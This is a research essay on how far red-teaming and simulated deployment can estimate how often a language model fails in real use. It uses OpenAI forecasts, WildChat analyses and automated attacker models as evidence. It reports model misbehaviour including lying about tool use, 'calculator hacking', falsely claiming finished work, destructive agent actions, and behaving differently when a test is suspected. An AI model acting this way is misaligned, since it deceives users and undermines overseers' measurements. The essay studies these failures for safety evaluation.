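# Constraining the search in red-teaming to estimate how often a failure will occur in deployment

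## What a failure found by red-teaming says about deployment

Red-teaming means testing an AI model by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Testers write an input (a prompt), read the model's response, and revise the input until the model produces something its developer does not want. The testers may be people, other AI models or search algorithms. The name comes from war games in which American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams", and it reached AI through cybersecurity, where a red team acts as an intruder. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives this history in its summary of a workshop on AI testing.

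A successful red team finds an input that makes the model respond badly. Developers and regulators usually also want to know how often the model will respond that way in deployment. According to CSET's summary, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but as testers currently practise it, it does not quantify the risk.

### Existence, occurrence and rate

The target model is the model under test. A failure is a response that meets a stated criterion of misbehaviour, which testers must set before counting failures. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a failure on one run and a harmless response on another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define the elicitation probability of an input x, written p(x), as the chance that x produces a given behaviour. Testers can estimate it by sending x many times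 and calculating the share of responses that fail. In the paper's tests, many inputs had an elicitation probability above zero but below 1 per cent, including some jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) that the model mostly refused.

The deployment distribution, D, assigns to each possible input the probability that it is the next one to reach the model in use. The deployment rate, r, is the average of p(x) over D:

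r = Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x.

The failure rate r is the share of uses that end in a failure. Very different models can have the same r. It is one in a million for a model that always fails on one input in a million and never on the rest, and also for a model that fails once in a million tries on every input. A red team could have an input that reliably makes the first model fail, but would struggle to reproduce a failure of the second at all.

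With these terms it is possible to separate three claims that people often run together:

- Existence: some input x has p(x) above zero.
- Occurrence: at least one failure will happen in N uses. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − r)^N.
- Rate: failures happen at rate r.

The occurrence formula follows from the definition of r. For N particular inputs, the chance of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is 1 minus the product of the terms 1 − p(x). If the inputs are independent draws from D, each term averages 1 − r and the product averages (1 − r)^N, so the chance of at least one failure averages 1 − (1 − r)^N. Real inputs are not quite independent, because users resend messages and copy prompts from one another. Failures therefore cluster, and for a given r the chance of seeing none is somewhat higher than the formula gives. *Estimating Tail Risks in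 Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same form to a slightly different event, that at least one query has an individual risk above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a red team has found one failing prompt. Nothing about that prompt settles whether r is one in a million or one in a billion, and the two possibilities look like this:

| Uses (N) | Expected failures, r = 1 in a million | Chance of at least one, r = 1 in a million | Chance of at least one, r = 1 in a billion |
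|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 100 | practically 100% | 9.5% |

If a failure occurs once in a million uses, a trial with 10,000 uses has a 99% chance of missing it, while a service with 100 million uses will produce about a hundred cases on average. This difference in scale is realistic, since Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed models at billions of queries a day. A developer can therefore truthfully report that testing found no failures and then release a model that fails every day.

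### Why a search breaks the link

The same problem arises with ordinary software. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) uses the example of a terrain warning system in an airliner. Automated testing finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain at which the warning sounds too late. This proves that the fault exists, but a certification authority also needs to know how often the combination occurs across the fleet. Ray and Thakkar argue that the rate matters even if the fault can be fixed, because it may determine whether a change is necessary and because the repaired program will have a residual failure rate of its own. The second reason also applies to language models, since a developer who trains a model to handle one failing prompt has learned little about other prompts that fail.

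For simple programs, testers can sometimes calculate the answer. In one of Ray and Thakkar's examples, small numbers are far more common as inputs than large ones, and the fault can occur only when the input is 50 or more. Such inputs make up 0.57 per cent of the total, so the failure rate cannot exceed that figure even if the program fails on all of them. The calculation needs a known D and a region with a clear boundary, and testers have neither when the inputs are prompts.

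A failing input x contributes D(x) · p(x) to the failure rate r, so r is at least that large. For any input longer than a few words, D(x) is tiny because almost nobody will type exactly that text, so the bound is useless in practice. A useful estimate also has to account for how much of D lies on other inputs that fail in the same way. The found prompt might be one of a large family, such as any question about drug doses from a user who claims to be a nurse, or it might stop causing the failure if someone moves a comma.

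If the testers had drawn x at random from D, its failure would have been evidence about the size of that family, since random draws seldom land on rare inputs. But x came from a search for failing inputs. A good enough search will find one whether such inputs make up a hundredth of D or a trillionth, so its success is about equally probable in both cases and gives no reason to favour either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the success rate of red-teaming against a model with an elevated risk to its success rate against a model with an acceptable risk. If a campaign succeeds nine times in ten against both, its outcome is no evidence about which model the testers have.

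Counting the attempts does not help estimate how often the failure will occur in deployment either. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last, Kaur counts them as a single trial because the prompts are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution.

Many red-teaming papers publish "attack success rates", but these percentages don't measure how often a failure will occur in deployment. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) accepts red-teaming as an "existence proof" but objects to researchers reading the percentages as measurements. One jailbreaking study it examines reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival. The rival method got one response per harmful request. The study's own method got 392, from eight samples at each of 49 settings of the model's sampling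 procedure, and only the best-scoring response counted. A request with an elicitation probability of 1 per cent would produce at least one failure in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or 98 per cent. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, the success rate for single responses stayed near 20 per cent at all but the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 responses rose as the sampling became more random.

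Even a success rate for single responses would be an average over the testers' own list of requests, and such lists do not resemble ordinary traffic. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a large public set of chatbot conversations. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as close to one another as to the real queries. Kaur also argues that unless some assumption links the test distribution to the deployment distribution, a test that finds no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, because the failures may occur on inputs the test did not include. Likewise, failures on a test set place no useful lower limit on r if ordinary users never send inputs like the ones in it.

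### Measuring how hard a search has selected

A success is some evidence about D after a light search, but almost none after a heavy one. To use this difference, we need to measure the search's optimisation pressure, which is how strongly it selects among inputs. The usual unit is the bit, an idea that goes back to Yudkowsky (2008), *Measuring Optimization Power*. The number of bits is the base-two logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that a random draw would do at least as well as the outcome the search achieved. A probability of one in 1,024 gives 10 bits, and one in a billion gives about 30.

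The measured amount of selection depends on what one draws from. If the draws are random strings of letters, getting any English sentence takes an enormous amount of selection. For a claim about deployment, the draws have to come from D, and getting an everyday question from D takes hardly any.

The simplest search draws n inputs from D and keeps the worst. It can make any given set of inputs at most n times as probable as it was under D, which is a pressure of at most log2 n bits. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves a slightly tighter limit on the average shift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the original. This shift is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. For 1,024 draws, the limit is about 8.6 bits, compared with 10 bits under the simple limit. The paper studies the selection of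 model responses, but the same mathematics applies to prompts. Earlier work had treated the formula as exact, but the paper shows that the true value can be far lower. With only two equally likely outcomes, it never exceeds one bit, however many draws one takes.

When the amount of searching is limited and known, finding a failure gives some information about how often it will occur in deployment. Suppose testers draw n inputs from the deployment distribution D and sample one response to each, and the search succeeds if any response is a failure. If r is the failure rate on D, the probability q that the search succeeds is at most n · r, so r is at least q/n. For example, if searches of 1,000 draws succeed half the time, r is at least one in 2,000. Testers need to repeat the search to estimate q well, because a single success gives only a rough idea of it.

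All of this assumes that the draws are blind. Suppose a failure requires 30 features of a prompt to be right, each feature is right in half of ordinary inputs independently of the rest, and the target model's responses get visibly worse with each feature that is right. A tester who changes one feature at a time and keeps the changes that help will find the failure in about 30 tries. That input has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being drawn from D, so the search has applied 30 bits of pressure, whereas 30 blind draws could have applied fewer than five. A reader points out in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that effort and selection are separate quantities. A log of queries records only the effort. Human testers are just as hard to account for, because someone who thinks for an hour before typing has rejected many candidate prompts without recording them.

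### Unrestricted searches and natural ones

*Project* (Roger, 2025), a short research proposal by the Anthropic researcher Fabien Roger, divides existing searches for bad behaviour into two groups and argues that both are inadequate. One is the "no-holds-barred" search, in which any input counts if it makes the model do something it should never do, such as help build a biological weapon. Roger puts the whole jailbreaking literature in this group. People are very good at this kind of search, but in his view the results are close to useless for understanding failures that arise naturally. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of prompt-optimisation algorithms, because they find strings that real users are unlikely to produce.

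The other group tries to keep its inputs natural, using only those that are analogous to realistic future situations or that do not hint too heavily at the bad behaviour. Roger's examples are the evaluation group Apollo's tests for scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) and the odd model behaviour that people post on Twitter. He considers these searches more relevant but "very hand-wavy". There is no shared standard for what counts as natural, so nobody can compare two methods or organise a contest for the best natural input, and people argue about whether each new example was cherry-picked.

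Checking that a failing prompt looks typical is not enough to establish whether the failure will occur in deployment. In a footnote on AdvBench, Roger describes giving an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, several AdvBench requests as examples and looking at the probability it assigned to another. The probability was on the order of 2^−30, or about one in a billion, even though the request was short and of exactly the expected kind. So even if a failing prompt looks ordinary for its collection, Roger couldn't tell whether the failure would occur in a million uses, because the probability of one prompt doesn't indicate how many equally improbable prompts also fail.

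Roger instead proposes that a search should succeed if and only if a similarly egregious input would also have come up in natural deployment, leaving aside deliberate attacks. His method for meeting this standard restricts the search to the random seeds of a simulated user. Whatever the method's merits, the standard seems to be the right one for a claim about frequency, because it ties the search's success to N and D rather than to anyone's sense of what looks realistic.

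### When frequency is the wrong question

Roger's dismissal of unrestricted search holds only for natural failures, and his standard deliberately excludes attackers. Attackers also search for failures. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon tries many prompts, reads about what has worked for others, and sends the best one repeatedly. If he can keep sending it, a prompt that works one time in a hundred serves him nearly as well as one that always works. Because he doesn't choose prompts the way ordinary users do, a failure rate of one in a million among benign users doesn't limit what he can obtain.

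Adding hostile users to D does not fix this. Suppose one use in 100,000 is hostile and half of those succeed. Hostile users then cause five failures per million uses, five times as many as benign users cause if benign use fails one time in a million. The total is a correct average, but it describes the risk poorly because it would jump if someone published a working jailbreak. There is also little data to estimate it from. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic, and notes that test prompts far from ordinary use may be close to real attacks, as their designers intend.

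For misuse, the better question is how much effort a determined person needs. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) lists what a tester has to settle first, including whether the users are adversarial, how many malicious ones there are, what computing resources they have, and whether they can query the model repeatedly. Repeated querying matters because a company can ban an account or patch a weakness, so an attack that needs unlimited undisguised queries may be stopped before it succeeds. Wang and colleagues recommend that some testers of a workplace product behave like benign office staff while others play an intruder who has logged in. Only the benign group's failures are evidence of how often the product will fail its intended users.

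How often a failure will occur is the right question when the user isn't seeking the failure, as when a coding assistant claims to have run a test that it skipped, or a chatbot endorses a delusion. It isn't always clear whether the user is seeking the failure. A person in distress may push a conversation somewhere very strange over several hours without trying to break the model. That conversation belongs to D as much as a request for a recipe does, and a red team that discards it as unnatural will underestimate r.

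## Fixing the distribution of inputs and measuring without a search

To estimate r, testers need inputs drawn from D. Before a release they have none, because nobody has used the new model yet, so they have to choose a substitute. They can use logs of recent conversations with the previous model, a public collection of chatbot conversations, or messages from a simulator, which is a language model trained to write messages like those of real users.

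Each stand-in for D is inaccurate in a different way. Logs record recent requests, but those requests went to an older model, and only the developer can read the logs. Anyone can use a public collection of conversations, but it becomes outdated, and people who agree to publish their conversations may keep some subjects out of them. A simulator can supply as many messages as the testers want, but it will omit kinds of requests that were missing from its training data. Some simulated users are not meant to represent D. In the mental health tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, simulated users hold long conversations with the models. OpenAI made these users deliberately adversarial and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

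Testers also have to decide what counts as one use. The OpenAI studies of chatbot traffic described below count single responses. If a failure occurs in one response in 10,000, and failures are spread evenly across conversations, about one in 200 conversations of 50 responses will contain a failure, so the same model's failure rate is about fifty times higher per conversation than per response.

### Random sampling as the baseline

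The simplest way to measure r uses no search. Testers draw n inputs at random from the stand-in for D, sample one response to each, and estimate r as k/n, where k is the number of responses that fail. The inputs are not selected for being likely to cause failures, so the optimisation pressure is zero bits, and the estimate is right on average for the distribution the inputs came from. One response per input is enough, because the expected number of failures is nr however the failures are spread over the inputs.

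The typical error is about 1/√k of the estimate, where k is the number of failures observed. Suppose the true rate r is 5 in 100,000 and the testers draw 200,000 inputs. They can expect about 10 failures, with a typical error of about a third. If they see exactly 10, the true rate could plausibly be from 2.4 to 9.2 in 100,000, so sampling noise alone can make an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

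Random sampling is the baseline for judging any search. Sampling n responses finds about n · r failures, where r is the failure rate, and also gives an unbiased estimate of r. A search is worth running if it finds failures that n random samples would probably miss, or if it estimates r more precisely with the same compute.

### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI published a large trial of this baseline in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay old conversations with a new model. The procedure has six steps:

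1. Sample prefixes. From recent conversations with the deployed model, the testers pick user messages uniformly at random. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which is the prefix, and discard the rest.
2. Regenerate the response. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes the next response to each prefix in an environment that resembles production.
3. Audit. An automated pipeline looks through the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
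4. Freeze the judges. The testers add any new kind of misbehaviour to their list, and for each category they fix the prompt of a judge, a language model that decides whether a response is a failure.
5. Forecast. The share of responses that the judge flags is the predicted rate for that category.
6. Check after release. The testers run the same judges on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

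In the notation of the previous section, the forecast is Σ D(x) · p(x), with the old model's D and the new model's p(x). It will be accurate if users send the new model much the same inputs as they sent the old one, and if the new model behaves in the simulation as it does in production. The simulation is also approximate because the old model wrote the earlier responses in each prefix and the new model writes only the next one, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model's answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

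Keeping the judges fixed makes the failure rates measured before and after release comparable. But a judge that misses half of all failures will miss half both before and after release, so the forecast can look accurate even though both rates are too low.

The trial covers about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of the conversations are with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the others. The judges cover 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

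Even these logs cover only part of what people send to ChatGPT. They come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they exclude Temporary Chats, employees, Enterprise customers, the API, the coding agent Codex and every conversation with an attached file. Someone with a sensitive problem might well choose a Temporary Chat, so the rates for a subject like self-harm could differ in the excluded conversations.

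### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The main results use the second set. Nobody could have fitted those forecasts to the production results, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

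The simplest thing to know for a release decision is whether each kind of failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, a set of production prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Those prompts were found by a search, so this directly compares random sampling with selected inputs. Over three releases, the frequency of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 per cent).

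The difference shrinks over all 27 cases, which include the smaller changes. The simulation was right in 20 of them and Challenging Prompts in 16. Three of the six misses behind the 54 per cent concern extremist content, where the hard prompts had produced no failures from any model and so gave no direction, rather than the wrong one. This is still a weakness of a fixed test set.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the actual rates range from under 1 to several hundred in 100,000, so any forecast that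 predicts high rates for common failures and low rates for rare ones will correlate well with the outcome.

A tougher comparison is with the forecast that nothing will change, which costs nothing to make. Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses:

| Category | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
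| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Williams and colleagues penalized each forecast p according to how improbable it made the actual count. For K failures in N responses, the penalty is −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N. The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher, so the result doesn't support the hypothesis that simulation is better overall (p-value = 0.66). Common failures affect the score most. The simulation's success on lying about tools and its poor forecast for fabricated facts almost cancel out, and most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking.

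The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. OpenAI stresses the first figure because developers most need to know about large changes. But nobody can tell before release which categories will change that much, so the score over all 20 categories is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to believe a forecast of a large change.

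The simulation forecast rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047. This result is fragile, because the count was 8 of 9 in the blind forecasts and fell to 6 when the team corrected a mistake in its implementation of the baseline after seeing the outcomes. Williams and colleagues therefore decline to call the final result confirmatory. Turning a score on hard prompts into a rate also required fitting a line to just three earlier models in each category, which would be a weak basis for any forecast.

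The prediction was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a decrease when the rate in fact tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far one can rely on the current method.

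Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit step works. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment found it. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT traffic from that period. But this is a single retrospective success on a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how likely the audit is to find a rare one.

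### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because of errors in D or in p(x). To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 after its release on prefixes from its own deployment. This simulation used the right model and the right prefixes, so any remaining gap between the simulated and actual rates has to come from the environment. The difference between this simulation and the one on GPT-5.2's prefixes shows the effect of using old prefixes.

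The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between its sampling pipeline and the one in production, which it has since fixed. For these releases, earlier conversations were a reasonable stand-in for D, and the harder problem was getting the model to behave in the test as it does in deployment.

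Developers can measure the environment's error before a release by simulating a model that is already deployed. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 in July 2026, the typical error for disallowed content was a factor of 1.2, and most of the errors were small enough that they could be sampling noise. For deceptive and other misaligned behaviour, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be noise.

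OpenAI also changed how it makes the comparison. To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, it simulated both Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same prefixes and compared the two simulations. This should cancel out distortions that affect both models equally, but not faults that affect only the new model. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of responses and that harmful mental health responses would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent, with no other clear change in disallowed content. It used a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so up to one category in ten could appear to change by chance.

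Changes to a pipeline can easily prevent the final step, checking its forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gave estimates for that model from a pipeline the company still called experimental. By July, OpenAI had changed the pipeline so much that it could not fairly compare those estimates with production rates. It promised to prioritize such checks for later models.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make p(x) differ between a test and real use. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will fail less often there than in deployment. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own conversations as real use or a test. It classified 5.4 per cent of the real conversations and 5.1 per cent of the simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, including coding benchmarks, mathematics problems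 and scheming tests, the figure was 99 to 100 per cent. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about tests unprompted, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit statements that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation. These appeared in 0.018 per cent of real conversations, 0.007 per cent of simulated ones and 27 per cent of the scheming tests. Surprisingly, the rate was lower in simulation than in real use. A reply under a forum post of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes this to tools that throw errors or files that change unexpectedly, which make the model wonder whether it is in a test. If so, the simulated rate is lower partly because the simulated environment is tidier than the real one.

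### Agents that use tools

Testers can replay a chat with little more than its text. A coding agent is harder to replay because it may make hundreds of calls to tools that read and change files, query servers and send messages, and its next step depends on what those calls return. Testers can rarely recreate all the systems behind those tools as they were. They also can't run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might cause the damage they are trying to forecast.

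Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with Codex running on GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each. The tool simulator could see the original session, so it could return the same result for an identical call and a plausible one for a similar call. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and had access to a database of past tool calls and their results and read-only access to network services.

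To test the result, the team gave a model the shared prefix and two endings in random order and asked it to tell the real ending from the simulated one. Without the extra resources, this realism judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. The team had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a careless judge doesn't fully explain the result. Still, the test shows only that one judge could not tell the endings apart. The more direct evidence is that when GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

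The simulations scored lower on realism with later models. In the same kind of comparison, the simulated ending won 42 per cent of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026. The later judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than the original judge, so either the simulations got worse or the judge got better.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the largest result for agents since the June paper. OpenAI ran Astra and Sol on the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks and counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The judge flagged 34 for Astra (0.063 per cent) and 73 for Sol (0.135 per cent), a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

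Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, makes these results harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer of these flags than Sol. The filter can only catch suspicions that a model writes down. OpenAI treats the figures as evidence about use inside the company, because outside users send different work.

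One check on the agent forecasts is encouraging. The simulation had predicted that Sol would take more of these serious actions than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's actual use of Sol.

### WildChat as a public stand-in

Outside researchers have no access to production logs. The best-known substitute is WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations come from people who agreed to have them published in return for free access to ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI could test how well WildChat stands in for D by comparing the results with its own logs.

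The first of two published analyses, which cover different sets of models, is in the paper by Williams and colleagues. It covers GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each of which wrote new final responses to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent logs. Forecasts from WildChat of which of two models would do better in a category were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

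The second analysis, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), adds GPT-5 and the older model o3 and uses 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95 per cent of them fell within a factor of about 11. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 responses from 1 in 100,000, but not to tell whether a rate has doubled. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at a rate similar to its rate in production. Old conversations can therefore expose failures peculiar to a new model, even though no model in 2023 could have produced them.

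The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, including lying about tools, fabricating facts and claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the rest. That ratio seems inconsistent with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, because six of the eight are the agentic ones and a multiplicative error can never be below 1. The two numbers presumably come from different calculations. Errors were also significantly larger for the agentic categories on a separate statistical score, so the forecasts do seem to be worse there. This is to be expected from the data, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consist of a single greeting.

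Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and some judges rely on it to tell a lie from a mistake. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6 to 4.0 in the five-model analysis and from 2.5 to 3.1 in the three-model one. For concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a guess as fact, the error roughly tripled.

WildChat may be better at ranking models than at measuring rates. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that stages long conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may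 provide evidence about serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults such as overcompliance and made-up facts. If the second explanation is right, the agreement would not show how often any serious failure occurs.

OpenAI did all of this validation on its own models, and WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models. It is unknown whether WildChat predicts failure rates equally well for another company's models, and only a company with production logs can find out.

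### When users and models change

A deployment rate is specific to the period in which it is measured. Williams and colleagues tracked the weekly rate of each kind of failure under GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when OpenAI moved to the next model. The change of model mattered more only in the categories whose rates changed most. Some of the weekly variation may be due to changes that OpenAI made to the system prompt during a deployment, but users' requests also shift with the seasons, the news and new features. Williams and colleagues sampled prefixes from long periods to get broader coverage, but now think the most recent weeks would have been a better choice.

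D also depends on the model, and more recent logs do not solve this problem. Once people discover that a new model can manage their accounts or finish a week's programming, they will ask it to. The old logs contain few such requests because the old model would have failed at them. The finding that old prefixes caused errors of at most about 2.5 comes from a single update to a chat product whose basic abilities stayed much the same. Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

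OpenAI partly addressed this problem in its internal forecasts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by taking some of the coding sessions from staff who were already using a near-final version of the new model. Those sessions reflect what people ask of the new model, but only people who work at OpenAI.

### The smallest rate a sample can detect

The number of draws limits how low a failure rate random sampling can reliably detect. If failures occur at rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent draws is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−nr), which falls to 5 per cent when nr is about 3. So if n draws produce no failures, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that r is below about 3/n. Sheahan and Carroll make the equivalent point that a failure with a rate of 3 in 100,000 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in the 100,000 WildChat conversations.

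In the Astra test, the judge's scale has a level above the serious actions described earlier, for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. Neither model received such a flag in 54,218 tasks. If the judge would have caught every case, the rule puts the rate below about one in 18,000 for tasks like those in the sample. A company whose staff run a million such tasks could still see up to 55 cases.

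Finding a kind of failure that nobody has thought of takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour once it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, this gave a threshold of 2.9 in 100,000, nearly seven times the 3/n figure for the same sample. The audit found nothing new, which is evidence against any unknown behaviour more common than the threshold, if the assumption about the audit holds.

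OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and many of the failures that worry developers most are rarer than that. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and testers would need 30 million conversations without a failure to rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting for the bias, and other researchers extrapolate from the worst inputs in a smaller sample. Neither approach will help with a failure that only occurs on requests nobody made to the old model.

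## Limiting how improbable a prompt may be

Testers need about 3/r random samples to be fairly sure of finding a failure that occurs at rate r, so to find very rare failures they have to search. The most common way to keep a search close to ordinary use is to penalise or forbid prompts to which a language model assigns a low probability. Whether this supports a claim about r depends on how testers measure improbability and on whose text the language model imitates.

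### Perplexity and KL divergence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a whole prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long prompts therefore have low probabilities, so testers usually compare prompts by perplexity, which corrects for length. If a prompt of T tokens has probability P, its perplexity is P^(−1/T). A perplexity of 20 means the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a random pick from 20 equally likely options. Under a good model, ordinary English has a far lower perplexity than strings of random characters.

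A prompt can have low perplexity and still be very improbable. At a perplexity of 20, a 100-token prompt has a probability of 20^−100, or about 10^−130.

Perplexity describes a single text, whereas the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions. Suppose testers train an attacker, a language model that writes test prompts, and it produces prompt x with probability Q(x). Its divergence from the deployment distribution D is

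K = Σ Q(x) · ln[Q(x)/D(x)], summed over all prompts x.

K is zero if the attacker writes exactly as users do, and it grows as the attacker favours prompts that users seldom send. K is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Testers who have a model of D can estimate K by sampling prompts from the attacker and averaging ln Q(x) − ln D(x).

### The KL penalty in automated red-teaming

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained one language model, the attacker, to write questions that would make a chatbot reply offensively. The attacker and the chatbot were both versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Before this training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and a classifier judged 3.7 per cent of the chatbot's replies offensive. Fine-tuning the attacker on the questions that had drawn offensive replies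 raised this to 8.7 per cent. The team then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the attacker when the chatbot replied offensively and penalising the attacker's KL divergence from its fine-tuned version.

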